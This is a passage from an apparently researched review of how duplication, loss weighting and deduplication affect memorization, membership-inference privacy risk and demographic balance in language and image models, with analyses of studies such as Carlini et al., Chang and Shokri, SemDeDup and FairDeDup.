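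### How memorization rises with exposure

Giving an example more weight is equivalent on average to duplicating it, which is why exposure can be measured as copies × loss weight × passes. This formula helps identify texts that a model might reproduce, but it can't predict how often the model will do so, partly because the three factors aren't fully interchangeable.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) provide the most detailed evidence on copies in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They gave GPT-Neo models, with up to 6 billion parameters, the opening of a passage from the training data and counted the passage as memorized if the model produced the next 50 tokens exactly. They tested 1,000 passages at each level of repetition, from 2 copies to 900. Each doubling of the number of copies raised the share of passages memorized by roughly the same number of percentage points.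 The models rarely reproduced passages that had only a few copies. At 100 copies, the model with 2.7 billion parameters reproduced 53.6% of passages when given 150 tokens of context.

Carlini and colleagues also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models Lee and colleagues trained on C4, with and without deduplication. Among passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original C4, the model trained on the original data memorized 3.6%, and the model trained on data with exact repeats removed memorized 1.2%. Deduplication helped for passages with up to about 100 copies and made no difference above that. Carlini and colleagues suspected that deduplication had missed some copies, since no practical method catches every near-duplicate in hundreds of gigabytes of text. If so, many copies of the most repeated passages remained.

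Extra passes over the training data seem to make a model reproduce a passage less often than extra copies of the passage do. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, let models generate text freely and counted how often training passages appeared in it. Passages with 10 copies appeared about 1,000 times as often as passages with one. If each doubling of the copies had the same effect, it would multiply the rate by about eight, but doubling the passes multiplied it by only about three.

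Part of this gap may come from the kind of text that people copy. Licence notices and form letters have many copies and are also easy to predict. Carlini and colleagues found that T5, a family of models that fill in missing words, memorized passages with 138 to 158 copies more easily than passages with 159 to 196, because many in the first group were mostly blank space. *Hubble* avoids this problem because its developers chose what to insert and how often. They found that memorization depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the dataset, so a password that appears once is memorized better in a small dataset than in a large one.

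Recent work on fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller dataset, also finds that repetition is important but isn't the only factor in memorization. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) trained a classifier to predict which texts a model would memorize. Using only the number of duplicates and how far each text could be compressed, the classifier reached an AUC of about 0.95 on a collection of chatbot conversations. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random memorized text above a random unmemorized one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) But when they removed duplicates from the classifier's data, they could still predict memorization well from how easily the original model fitted each text, so two texts with equal exposure can carry very different risks of being memorized.

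At low exposure, extra repetition may do almost nothing. The Pile, the dataset behind Pythia, has what its makers called weights, but they implemented these by duplication, repeating high-quality sources such as Wikipedia up to three times. Some documents were held out at random for testing, and Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this split as a randomized experiment in *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*. For each source, they compared up to 1,000 documents that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia had trained on with up to 1,000 that it had not. The differences were small on all four of their measures, including whether the model could continue a 40-token prompt with the exact next 10 tokens. However, an average over many documents could hide a few that the model memorized well.

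### Near-copies that deduplication misses

A moderate weight is more of a concern when deduplication has failed. Suppose a 100-word notice about a named person appears on 30 websites, and each site has changed four words in different places. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) deduplicated *FineWeb2*, an open dataset of web text in over 1,000 languages, using MinHash on runs of five words. Their settings flag a pair of documents with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, where s is the share of runs the two have in common. Any two versions of the notice differ at eight words, and each difference alters five runs, so if the changes are well spaced, the versions share only 56 of their 136 distinct runs, or 41%. The chance of flagging such a pair is about 1%, so most of the 30 versions would survive.

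Now suppose that all 30 near-copies survive deduplication and a developer gives texts of this kind a weight of 4 to reduce a bias. The model's exposure to the notice in each pass is 30 × 4 = 120, the same as for 120 copies with a weight of 1. If deduplication had left only one copy, the exposure would have been 4. Weighting by content makes this worse because near-copies have similar content, so they all tend to get the high weight.

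Near-copies count for slightly less than exact ones. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on books into which they had inserted 100-token passages, then used the model's loss to infer which passages had been in its training data. The AUC was 0.59 with a single copy of a passage and 0.90 with 10 exact copies. When the copies differed from the original in four tokens each, the AUC was 0.87, so they kept about 90% of the gain from repetition. With 32 changed tokens, it was 0.68. This was a test of membership inference, and exact recitation might be more sensitive to the changes.

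The figure of 120 is better compared with Carlini and colleagues' results for GPT-Neo, where repetition on that scale led to frequent memorization. Their threshold of about 100, above which deduplication stopped helping, isn't comparable because it is based on copies in the original data, while 120 is the exposure that remains after deduplication. The estimate also assumes that the weight keeps its full effect despite clipping, the optimizer and forgetting.

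### Pipelines that deduplicate and then repeat

Some developers restore part of the repetition they removed, which Penedo and colleagues call rehydration. They keep one document from each cluster of near-duplicates and record how many the cluster had. They run their quality filters and calculate what share of documents the filters remove at each cluster size. They include 10 copies of each document from the cluster size with the lowest removal rate, one copy where the rate is above the overall average, and a number in between for the rest.

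The reasoning is that moderate repetition on the web is a sign of quality. In French and most of the other languages checked, the filters removed a larger share of the documents with no duplicates and of those with the most duplicates than of those in between. An earlier scheme set the number of copies by hand and gave the most copies to the most duplicated documents, from 3 for a document with 2 to 5 duplicates up to 10 for one with over 1,000.

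Penedo and colleagues measured the benefit by training models with 1.46 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens in each of nine languages. They report that rehydration generally gave a "strong performance uplift", even in languages where deduplication alone had helped little, but they show the size of the uplift only in a chart. The benchmarks covered reading comprehension, general knowledge, language understanding and common-sense reasoning. None of these benchmarks measures memorization, so the finding that rehydration has "little downside" doesn't extend to copying.

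By the exposure formula, the rule reduces the risk of memorization for the most duplicated pages, where it is highest, because a page with 5,000 copies on the web will usually appear only once in the training data. But the rule can also give other pages more copies than they had before deduplication. If the favoured cluster size were four, a page with four slightly different versions on the web would appear in the training data as 10 identical copies. If the deduplication program split a larger family of near-copies into several clusters of four, each cluster would add 10 copies.

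Salesforce took another approach with its 4-billion- and 9-billion-parameter xGen-small models. *xGen-small Technical Report* (Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes keeping several near-duplicates from each cluster instead of one. Salesforce also recorded how often each document occurred and used this count as one signal of quality when later choosing what to repeat. It could then repeat a document by including different versions of it, which gave the model more varied wording.

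The *Mosaic Memory* results suggest that varying the wording would also reduce memorization, but only slightly unless the versions differed a lot. The timing of the repetition could matter more. xGen-small's training ends with a stage that uses only the highest-quality documents, so the model has little time left to forget anything repeated there. The benchmarks in the xGen-small report cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and long documents, so they don't show whether any late repetition increased copying.

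### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on some texts with extra copies and others with an equivalent loss weight, then compared how well the model memorized them. Li and colleagues compared the two methods but measured loss on held-out text, while Wei and colleagues measured memorization but used only extra copies.

*Memory Dial* (2026) blends the ordinary loss with a sharper version that pushes the model toward near-certainty about each token in its training data. Increasing the share of the sharper version lowered the loss even on passages that occurred only once, and repetition added to the effect. A developer can therefore strengthen memorization without adding copies, but this change applied to every example equally rather than giving some more weight. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy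 Loss* (2026) weights individual tokens rather than whole documents.

A direct test might not need many training runs. Researchers could write several thousand short biographies of invented people, assign each at random to a treatment, and train one model on all of them. Some would appear 4, 16 or 64 times with a weight of 1, and others once with a weight of 4, 16 or 64. If the two sets were equally easy to extract, developers could treat a loss weight as a number of copies when they check for memorization. Researchers could also place some of the weighted biographies early in training and others near the end to see how much timing matters.

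## Does fairness training expose the people it is meant to help?

Developers often use loss weights to make a classifier treat groups of people more equally. Many classifiers are small enough to train hundreds of times, so researchers can measure whether a fairness method makes a model reveal more about its training data. Two studies seem to disagree. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (Chang and Shokri, 2020) found that fairness training made the worst-served people easier to identify as members of the training data. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) tested more methods and found that plain reweighting often reduced this risk slightly.

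### How a fairness constraint led to memorization

Chang and Shokri used a standard called equalized odds, which requires a model's error rate to be nearly equal across demographic groups among people with the same true label, such as those who repaid a loan. To meet the standard, they used the reductions approach, which trains a series of classifiers. If errors are too frequent in one group, the method gives those errors more weight when training the next classifier. The final model chooses at random among the classifiers in the series.

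The first experiment used 2,500 synthetic records so that the researchers could control the size of each group. One group made up 20% of the records, and only a tenth of that group had the negative label. This subgroup had about 50 records, and about 25 of them were used for training. An ordinary neural network correctly classified only 41.6% of the subgroup's test records, compared with 84.6% of those with the same label in the larger group.

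Chang and Shokri then ran a membership inference attack based on a loss threshold. They chose the best threshold for each subgroup, which a real attacker could do only by knowing the training data. Averaged over 30 runs, the attack's accuracy on the smallest subgroup was 61.8% with ordinary training and 69.2% with the fairness constraint. Guessing would score 50%. Accuracy on the other three subgroups changed by less than one percentage point.

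Choosing the best threshold after seeing the losses overstates the attack's accuracy when a subgroup is small. With 25 members and 25 non-members whose losses had the same distribution, the best threshold would still be right about 58% of the time. This inflates the figures for both models, but it can't easily explain the increase from one to the other.

Chang and Shokri attribute the exposure to memorization. The fairness constraint required the model to fit a small, difficult subgroup, and memorizing the records was easier than finding a general pattern in them. Training accuracy on the subgroup rose from 50.1% to 78.8%. In another set of runs, training accuracy rose by 33 points but test accuracy by only 12. The researchers also measured memorization by comparing the model's loss on each record with and without that record in the training data. The difference roughly doubled for the subgroup.

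Two variations support this account. Equal opportunity, a looser fairness standard, compares errors only among people with the positive label, so training did not push the model to fit the small negative subgroup. Training accuracy on that subgroup stayed at about 47%, and the attack's success stayed at about 61%. Chang and Shokri also tried post-processing, which changes a finished model's decisions without retraining it. The attack's success fell from 63.9% to 55.0%, but the method achieved equality mainly by making the model worse for the larger group, whose training accuracy on negative records fell from 85.6% to 48.4%.

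Chang and Shokri used decision trees up to ten levels deep on three real datasets, which covered law students, a bank's marketing campaign, and criminal defendants' records (COMPAS). In the table, the underserved subgroup is the one that the ordinary model classified less accurately than people with the same label in the other demographic group.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Underserved subgroup's share of the data | Attack success, ordinary model | Attack success, fair model |
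|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, race | 2.7% | 71.1% | 81.8% |
| Law school, gender | 2.5% | 72.4% | 78.8% |
| COMPAS, race | 15.6% | 61.1% | 64.8% |
| Bank, age | 12.0% | 61.1% | 64.4% |
| COMPAS, gender | 39.9% | 56.9% | 59.1% |

The risk rose in all five cases, and the two smallest subgroups had the largest increases. In the law school data divided by race, fairness training did little to help the subgroup. Its training accuracy rose from 43.4% to 54.3%, but its test accuracy rose only from 10.8% to 11.8%.

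That subgroup also belonged to the racial group that made up 84% of the data, so the people the constraint favored weren't a demographic minority. In the smaller racial group, attack success for people with the same label rose from 72.6% to 74.5%, which memorization doesn't readily explain, because the model's training accuracy on them fell from 70.1% to 54.5%.

The added exposure also depended on how much the model could memorize. For the underserved subgroup in the same data, the fairness constraint raised the attack success rate by about 2 percentage points in trees with five levels and by 8 points, to 95.5%, in trees with fifteen.

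The added privacy risk was small in shallow trees and absent with post-processing. Strobel and Shokri (2022) therefore go too far in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* when they cite these results as part of "strong experimental" evidence that individual privacy and group fairness are incompatible. They also cite a proof that some models can't satisfy a strict form of privacy and exact equality between groups at once, but developers usually accept approximate versions of both.

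### Why reweighting can lower the risk

Suleymanov and colleagues tested five fairness methods on ten versions of six real datasets, plus Chang and Shokri's synthetic one. They trained decision trees, neural networks and random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees. They used attacks based on loss thresholds as well as LiRA, which trains reference models with and without a record and checks which group the target model's output resembles more.

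| Method | What it changes | Effect on membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Loss weights, set once from the size of each subgroup | Small reductions for decision trees and neural networks |
| Synthetic data | The number of records in each subgroup | Small reductions for the same models, depending on the dataset |
| Disparate impact remover | Features that are correlated with the protected attribute | Sometimes higher, sometimes lower |
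| Reductions approach | The cost of errors, adjusted during training | Largest reductions in random forests, but poor results for decision trees and neural networks |
| Calibrated equalized odds | The finished model's outputs | Close to guessing, with large losses of accuracy in some subgroups |

None of the methods changed overall accuracy by more than about 3 points, but accuracy in individual subgroups moved by as much as 33.

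Because a loss weight acts on average like extra copies, one might expect reweighting to increase the risk for small subgroups. But the usual reweighting formula doesn't always give them more weight:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

In the synthetic data, the smallest subgroup gets a weight of 0.20 × 0.42 / 0.02 = 4.2. In Chang and Shokri's law school data divided by race, the smallest subgroup gets only 0.158 × 0.050 / 0.023 = 0.34, because the negative label is more common in its racial group than in the data overall. Reweighting makes those records count less in training, so it could well make them harder to identify.

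Even a weight above one can have either effect. To show why, Suleymanov and colleagues estimate how much the model's score for a record would change if that record were missing from the training data. A larger change makes membership easier to detect. For record i with weight wᵢ, among n records, the change is approximately

(wᵢ / n) × ∇sᵢ · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

Here ∇sᵢ and ∇ℓᵢ are the gradients of the record's score and loss, and H is the curvature of the total weighted loss, which measures how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. When curvature is high, one record can't move the parameters far, because doing so would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data.

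Increasing a record's weight multiplies its contribution to the training gradient. But the other records in its subgroup get the same weight, which increases the curvature of the loss and limits how far any one of them can move the model. The new weights may also improve the model's fit to the subgroup, which shrinks the gradients of its records.

Suppose a model has one parameter and a subgroup supplies a share a of the curvature. Giving the whole subgroup a weight of 4 multiplies the influence of each of its records by 4 / (4a + 1 − a). This multiplier is 3.1 if the subgroup supplies 10% of the curvature, but only 1.1 if it supplies 90%. If the model's better fit to the subgroup also halves the gradients of those records, the multipliers fall to 1.5 and 0.5, so the same weight increases the risk in the first case and reduces it in the second.

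The formula also suggests why small subgroups tend to be more vulnerable. If a subgroup supplies nearly all the curvature that matters for its own records, each record's influence is roughly inversely proportional to the subgroup's size. Suleymanov and colleagues found higher risk in small subgroups across all their models, attacks and fairness methods, although choosing thresholds afterwards may have exaggerated the pattern.

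This explains what can happen but doesn't predict what a particular model will do. The formula assumes a smooth model such as logistic regression, so it doesn't apply to decision trees, which have no gradients. A small gradient can also mean that the model has memorized the record.

### Why the two studies differ

The studies agree where they overlap most closely. Chang and Shokri found that the reductions approach did poorly on decision trees and a neural network, and Suleymanov and colleagues found the same for those kinds of model. The apparent disagreement comes mostly from the other methods and from random forests.

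Reweighting sets its weights once, from the size of each subgroup, and doesn't require the model to reach any particular accuracy. The reductions approach keeps adjusting how heavily it penalizes errors until the groups' training error rates are close. If a subgroup has only 25 examples, a flexible model can meet that requirement by memorizing them.

Reweighting may also have done little harm to privacy because it sometimes had little effect. Suleymanov and colleagues report the test accuracy of decision trees on the smallest subgroup in the synthetic data for three experimental set-ups. In two of them, reweighting raised accuracy by only 2 points, to 35% and 36%, while the reductions approach raised it to 45% and 54%. In the third, which reserved part of the data for the attack, reweighting raised accuracy from 20% to 54%, while the reductions approach raised it to 42%.

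The models differed in how much they could memorize. Suleymanov and colleagues stopped training their neural networks early to reduce overfitting. Their random forests could have up to half as many levels as the data had features, or 69 levels on a medical dataset with 138 features. These forests generally had the highest risk to begin with, so the reductions approach may have had more room to lower it.

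The choice of attack probably explains less of the difference, because Suleymanov and colleagues included a version of Chang and Shokri's attack and found similar patterns with all three attacks. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, trained models to recognize smiles in photographs, using far more images of one gender than the other. A fairness method reduced overall attack success from 59.8% to 53.2%, but that figure could hide increased exposure in a small subgroup. Attacks became stronger when the attacker compared the original model's outputs with those of the fairer model, which is possible if a developer replaces a public model with a debiased version.

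Results for individual groups in larger networks suggest a third possibility, that fairness training hardly changes the risk. Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, fine-tuned image and text classifiers on data with misleading patterns, such as waterbirds that nearly always appear against water. They set their attack to wrongly flag only 0.1% of examples that were not in the training data. In a dataset of celebrity photographs, it identified 4.61% of training images in the most exposed group of counterexamples, but only 0.27% in a group that followed the pattern.

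Training the model to minimize the worst group's loss barely changed the 4.61%, lowering it to 4.56%, and retraining only the last layer raised it to 4.77%. Both methods improved accuracy for the worst group, but neither removed the memorization that had already made its members easier to identify. Zhang and colleagues attacked all three versions using reference models with ordinary training, so they may have missed leakage specific to the fairness methods.

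### What happens when differential privacy is added

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a trained model. Suppose two datasets, D and D′, differ by one record, and M is the training method. For every set of possible models O, the method must satisfy

P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Developers often use DP-SGD, which clips each record's gradient to a maximum length and adds random noise at every training step.

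DP-SGD clips each record's gradient separately, so clipping can cancel a fairness method's weights even in a large batch. Training on extra copies of a record would avoid this, but the privacy guarantee covers only one copy. For four copies together, ε is four times as large, so if ε is 1 for one copy, the factor e^ε rises from about 2.7 to 55. Making synthetic records from real ones creates a similar problem, because one person's data can then affect several training records.

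When Suleymanov and colleagues combined differential privacy with the fairness methods, attack success fell to within 2 points of guessing in most subgroups. The neural networks used ε = 8, which makes e^ε about 2,981. That guarantee is too loose to rule out much, so the measured protection came mainly from how the noise and clipping affected these particular attacks.

The reduction in risk often came with a sharp drop in accuracy. For random forests trained on the bank data without any fairness method, differential privacy cut accuracy on people with the favorable label by 55 percentage points in the younger group and 43 in the older one. This left accuracy on these people below 5% in both groups, while accuracy on people with the unfavorable label rose, because the model was predicting the unfavorable outcome for almost everyone. Such a model would score as nearly perfect on equalized odds,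 since its error rates are about the same in both groups.

Small subgroups have less data to outweigh the noise, but their size doesn't fully explain this collapse. Younger people with the unfavorable label made up only about 2% of Chang and Shokri's version of the bank data, yet the model's accuracy on them rose 14 points. In both age groups, the model lost accuracy on people with the rarer label.

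A fairness method can make the collapse in accuracy worse. In the COMPAS data divided by race, differential privacy alone reduced random forests' accuracy on the two favorable subgroups by 35 and 28 points. Adding the reductions approach increased those losses to 53 and 46 points, again leaving accuracy below 5%. Lower accuracy did not always bring more privacy. At ε = 5, the smallest COMPAS subgroup lost 28 to 45 points of accuracy, but its privacy risk stayed more than 2 points above guessing, with or without a fairness method.

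High overall accuracy doesn't rule out this kind of failure. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) reproduces results by Pannekoek and Spigler for a logistic regression model that predicts from census data whether a person has a high income. With differential privacy alone, accuracy was 62.6%, and the rate of high-income predictions differed by 8.8 points between groups. Adding a fairness constraint raised accuracy to 74.9% and cut the difference to 0.3 points. These results don't establish that the two mitigations work well together, because about three quarters of the people in the dataset have low incomes. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would have almost the same accuracy and no difference between groups.

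Differential privacy may also make the risk more equal, but the measured effect can depend on the attack. In *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and treated each digit as a group. Under an attack that used one loss threshold for all images, DP-SGD appeared to widen the gap in risk between the most and least exposed digits from 2.5 to 2.6 points. Under a stronger attack that used a separate threshold for each image, DP-SGD narrowed the gap from 4.9 to 3.5 points.

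Yang and colleagues also found that groups with more influence on training tended to leak more, so they clipped those groups' gradients more tightly. This narrowed the difference to 2.9 points but lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Tighter clipping is close to the opposite of upweighting, so the two could work against each other if a developer used both on the same group.

### How far this applies to pretraining

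None of these studies pretrained a language model. *Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling* (Matzken, Eger and Habernal, 2023) comes closest, fine-tuning GPT-2 on 3.6 million sentences from books. One of its debiasing methods added copies of passages with the gendered words swapped. This alone raised the share of training texts that an attack identified from 6.0% to 7.6%. Differential privacy alone lowered the share to 5.7%, and the two together lowered it to 2.9%.

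The pair did 4.4 points better than expected from their separate effects, but this is weak evidence that they help each other. The attack could wrongly flag up to 10% of non-members, and random guessing at that rate would identify 10% of members, more than the attack did in any of these tests. Matzken and colleagues also changed how the attack calculated losses when the training data included swapped text, and they think this partly explains the low figure.

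The model trained with differential privacy alone had also learned very little from the books. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 91, compared with 18 after ordinary fine-tuning. Its bias scores were almost identical to those of the original GPT-2. The finding that differential privacy didn't increase bias may therefore only mean that the model had barely changed.

The risk could be smaller in pretraining than in these classifiers. A debiasing weight might apply to millions of texts rather than 25 records, and the model may train on each text only once or twice. Next-token prediction also has no direct equivalent of equalized odds, which compares errors on a labeled decision, so developers are less likely to keep adjusting weights until the model fits a small group. Pretraining would most resemble these classifiers when a small set of texts, such as the few available biographies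 in a rare language, gets a high weight over many passes.

Developers can check for that case by comparing the model's loss on the upweighted texts with its loss on similar texts outside the training data. If loss falls much more on the upweighted texts, the model is probably memorizing them. Developers also need to report membership inference and copying separately for these texts, because an overall average can hide an increase in a small group. In Chang and Shokri's synthetic data, the affected subgroup was 2% of the records, so its 7.4-point increase in risk would have raised the overall average by only 0.15 points.

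## Whom does deduplication remove?

Deduplication can change who appears in the training data as well as how often a model copies it. Pictures are removed based only on how closely they resemble each other, so if one group's pictures are more alike than another's, that group loses more of them. In the main experiment on this question, an image model trained on deduplicated data treated men and women less equally but age groups more equally. Results for language models are mixed.

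### How deduplication by meaning works

*SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that developers still use. A program first turns each image into an embedding with an existing model such as CLIP. It then groups the images into clusters and compares only those in the same cluster, as OpenAI did in its search for near-duplicates. With 50,000 clusters, a dataset of 440 million captioned web images needs about 5 trillion comparisons instead of 190 quadrillion.

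The program ignores captions and compares images by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Images whose similarity is above a chosen threshold count as duplicates. From each group of duplicates, the program keeps the image least similar to the center of the cluster and deletes the rest.

The similarity threshold determines whether the program removes only copies or also similar pictures. At 0.97, it removed 28% of the images, including many that were the same picture with a different crop, margin or color filter. One cluster held about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag. To remove half the dataset, Abbas and colleagues had to lower the threshold to about 0.88. At lower thresholds, the program increasingly treats different photographs of similar things, such as two golden retrievers in two parks, as duplicates.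 It may discard a picture of one person because it resembles a picture of someone else.

Removing half the data lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, by less than half a percentage point. It also made little difference which image the program kept from each group. When it kept 40% of the data, accuracy was 66.9% whether it chose the least typical image or a random one, and 66.7% when it chose the most typical.

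Later projects have adapted the method. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes removing about 30% of a video dataset and keeping the highest-resolution copy from each group. *IronViT* (2026) applies a threshold of 0.85 to images, and NVIDIA's data-processing software includes a version for text.

### Why groups can lose different shares

In an invented example, a dataset has 600 photos of men and 400 of women. The men's photos fall into groups of two similar images on average, and the women's into groups of 2.5. Keeping one photo from each group leaves 300 photos of men and 160 of women, so women's share falls from 40% to about 35%, even though the program applies the same similarity threshold to everyone.

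CLIP's embeddings do differ in this way. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) measured the average similarity between face photographs within each group, using the FairFace dataset, which annotators had labeled by perceived gender, race and age. The average was 0.592 for women and 0.566 for men, and 0.573 for White people and above 0.62 for Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian people. Age made the largest difference, with averages of 0.573 for people in their forties, 0.623 for those over 70 and 0.692 for children under three.

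If the same pattern held among the most similar pairs, deduplication would remove more pictures of women, of several Asian groups, and of the very young and very old. The averages don't show whether it does, because they are far below any threshold a developer would use. Groups differ in how often websites repost their pictures, which could have the opposite effect. If most reposted photographs showed male politicians and athletes, removing the copies would raise women's share.

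### What happened to CLIP

Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *FairDeDup*, tested the effect on trained models. They used the approximately 375 million captioned images still available from LAION-400M, a public dataset collected from the web. They trained one CLIP model on all of these images, one on the half that SemDeDup kept, and one on a half chosen by their modified rule, FairDeDup. Overall accuracy barely changed. On ImageNet, the correct label was among the model's top five guesses 89.9% of the time with the full data and 89.7% with either half.

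To measure fairness, they used FACET, a set of photographs in which reviewers had labeled people with one of 52 occupations or other roles. The model had to match each person to a caption naming the role. If it recognized 80% of the masculine-presenting people in a role and 70% of the feminine-presenting people, the gap for that role was .10. The table gives the average and the largest gap across roles.

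| Groups compared | Gap | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine presentation | Average | .104 | .113 | .109 |
| Masculine and feminine presentation | Worst | .303 | .346 | .298 |
| Lighter and darker skin | Average | .100 | .112 | .105 |
| Lighter and darker skin | Worst | .354 | .342 | .320 |
| Middle-aged and younger | Average | .063 | .059 | .075 |
| Middle-aged and younger | Worst | .268 | .230 | .225 |
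| Middle-aged and older | Average | .098 | .096 | .087 |
| Middle-aged and older | Worst | .252 | .248 | .153 |

With SemDeDup, the average gender gap grew by 9% and the worst gender gap by 14%. The average skin-tone gap grew by 12%, but the worst skin-tone gap shrank, as did all four age gaps.

The worst gaps are the least reliable figures, because each comes from a single role. Slyman and colleagues included any role with at least 25 people in both groups. In a group of 25, one more mistake changes the gap by .04, which is almost the whole rise from .303 to .346. They don't report how many people the worst role had. The averages draw on more people, but neither they nor the worst gaps come with a measure of how much results vary between training runs. That variation could be large on individual tests. Accuracy at reading handwritten digits rose from 39% with the full data to 55% after SemDeDup,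 and it isn't obvious why removing similar web images would cause that.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from deduplication itself. Every model made 16 passes over its data, so the models with half the data trained for about half as many steps. Training length affects accuracy. Abbas and colleagues raised ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 69.2% by training longer on a deduplicated half. A third model, trained on a random half of LAION-400M, would have shown the effect of less data and shorter training alone. *Different Defects, Different Effects* (2026), a study of face-recognition data, includes this kind of control and compares removing duplicates with matched random removal.

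A second test gave a similar picture for gender. Slyman and colleagues searched about 11,000 FairFace photographs with 240 captions, such as one describing a smart person, and looked at the 1,000 best matches for each. They measured skew as

skew = ln(group's share of the matches / group's share of all the photographs)

With the full data, the overrepresented gender's share of the matches was typically about 13% higher than its share of the photographs, and after SemDeDup it was 17% higher. For race, the most favored group's excess fell from 54% to 49%, but the least favored group's shortfall grew from 42% to 44%. The results for age were mixed in the same way.

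### Whose pictures disappeared

A trained model's behavior doesn't directly show whose pictures the program removed. Slyman and colleagues therefore also deduplicated the FACET photographs, whose labels they could count, and repeated this with ten random clusterings.

The share of people with a label other than masculine fell from 32.92% to 31.91%. The share with darker skin, or with no clear skin-tone label, fell from 51.28% to 50.46%, and the share not labeled middle-aged fell from 44.74% to 43.62%. All three changes are small, but they are in the direction the similarity figures suggest.

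The gender figures imply that pictures of people outside the masculine group were about 5% less likely than pictures of masculine-presenting people to survive deduplication. By the same calculation, captions containing "woman" were about 9% less likely than captions containing "man" to survive OpenAI's filters for DALL·E 2.

Removing pictures of a group doesn't necessarily make a model worse at recognizing that group. Younger and older people's share of the labeled photographs fell, yet SemDeDup reduced the age gaps in the trained model. The two results come from different sets of images, so the age balance of LAION-400M may have changed differently. The deleted pictures may also have been so similar to the remaining ones that the model had little more to learn from them.

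A group's share of the data does correlate strongly with gender bias. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used classifiers to label almost 200 million people in the dataset. About 42% were labelled as men and 35% as women, and the gender of most of the rest was unclear. For words such as "sailor", they then compared the share of women in the matching images with how strongly CLIP linked the word to women. A linear fit explained 60–70% of the variation between words.

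This is a reason to check for a demographic shift, but it doesn't predict how much bias a particular round of deduplication will add. The new labels would allow a more direct test than the one on FACET, because researchers could run SemDeDup on LAION-400M and count the men and women before and after, without training a model.

### Choosing which picture to keep

Since CLIP's accuracy barely depends on which duplicate is kept, a developer can choose the one that improves the balance between groups. FairDeDup starts with 110 descriptions of people, such as "old black woman" and "young latino man". It puts each description into three short captions and averages their text embeddings. CLIP embeds text and images in the same space, so FairDeDup can measure how closely any photograph matches each description.

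Within a cluster, the program tracks the average similarity between the images it has kept and each description. When it reaches a new group of duplicates, it finds the description with the lowest average and keeps the image that best matches it. Suppose the photographs already kept in a cluster of doctors have an average similarity of 0.24 to "old white man" and 0.18 to "young black woman", the lowest average for any description. From the next group, the program would keep the photograph closest to "young black woman", delete the others and update the averages.

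The program keeps separate averages for each cluster. Otherwise, it might make up for a shortage of women among doctors by keeping more women among nurses, which would balance the totals and strengthen the stereotype. But if the clustering puts male dancers in one cluster and female dancers in another, the program can't balance them against each other.

FairDeDup and SemDeDup kept the same share of the data and trained for the same number of passes, so they can be compared more cleanly with each other than with the full dataset. FairDeDup had smaller gender and skin tone gaps than SemDeDup on every measure in the table. Its worst gender gap was .298, slightly below the full-data figure. In the labeled photographs, it recovered about 38% of the lost share for gender, 73% for skin tone and 39% for age.

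It did worse on some measures of age bias. The average gap between middle-aged and younger people was .075, compared with .059 for SemDeDup and .063 for the full data. In the FairFace searches, the most favored age group's excess was 34%, compared with 25% for SemDeDup and 27% for the full data. Slyman and colleagues don't explain these results, but the list of descriptions may be part of the reason. Of the 110 descriptions, 58 refer to young people, children or babies, 26 refer to old people, and none refers to the middle-aged.

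The rule also inherits CLIP's biases, because CLIP decides which photographs look like "a young Indian woman". The rule's advantage over upweighting is that it keeps only one image from each group and doesn't increase the model's exposure to any image. Whether the rule preserves the protection against copying is untested, because CLIP doesn't generate images.

### Pythia's mixed results

In *Are Models Biased on Text Without Gender-Related Language?*, Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia models trained on the Pile with versions trained on deduplicated data. They tested the models on pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". They excluded sentences with words that appear much more often near one pronoun than the other in the Pile. They counted a model as neutral on a pair if it gave neither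 sentence more than 1.65 times the probability of the other.

They used five sets of sentences, three written with ChatGPT and two from older tests of gender bias. The table shows how deduplication changed the percentage of neutral pairs, averaged over the five sets with equal weight.

| Model size (parameters) | Sets with more neutral pairs | Sets with fewer neutral pairs | Average change, in percentage points |
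|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 5 | 0 | +5.8 |
| 160 million | 0 | 5 | −2.2 |
| 410 million | 1 | 4 | −5.3 |
| 1.4 billion | 0 | 5 | −7.9 |
| 2.8 billion | 3 | 2 | +0.8 |
| 6.9 billion | 4 | 1 | +4.0 |
| 12 billion | 1 | 4 | −4.4 |

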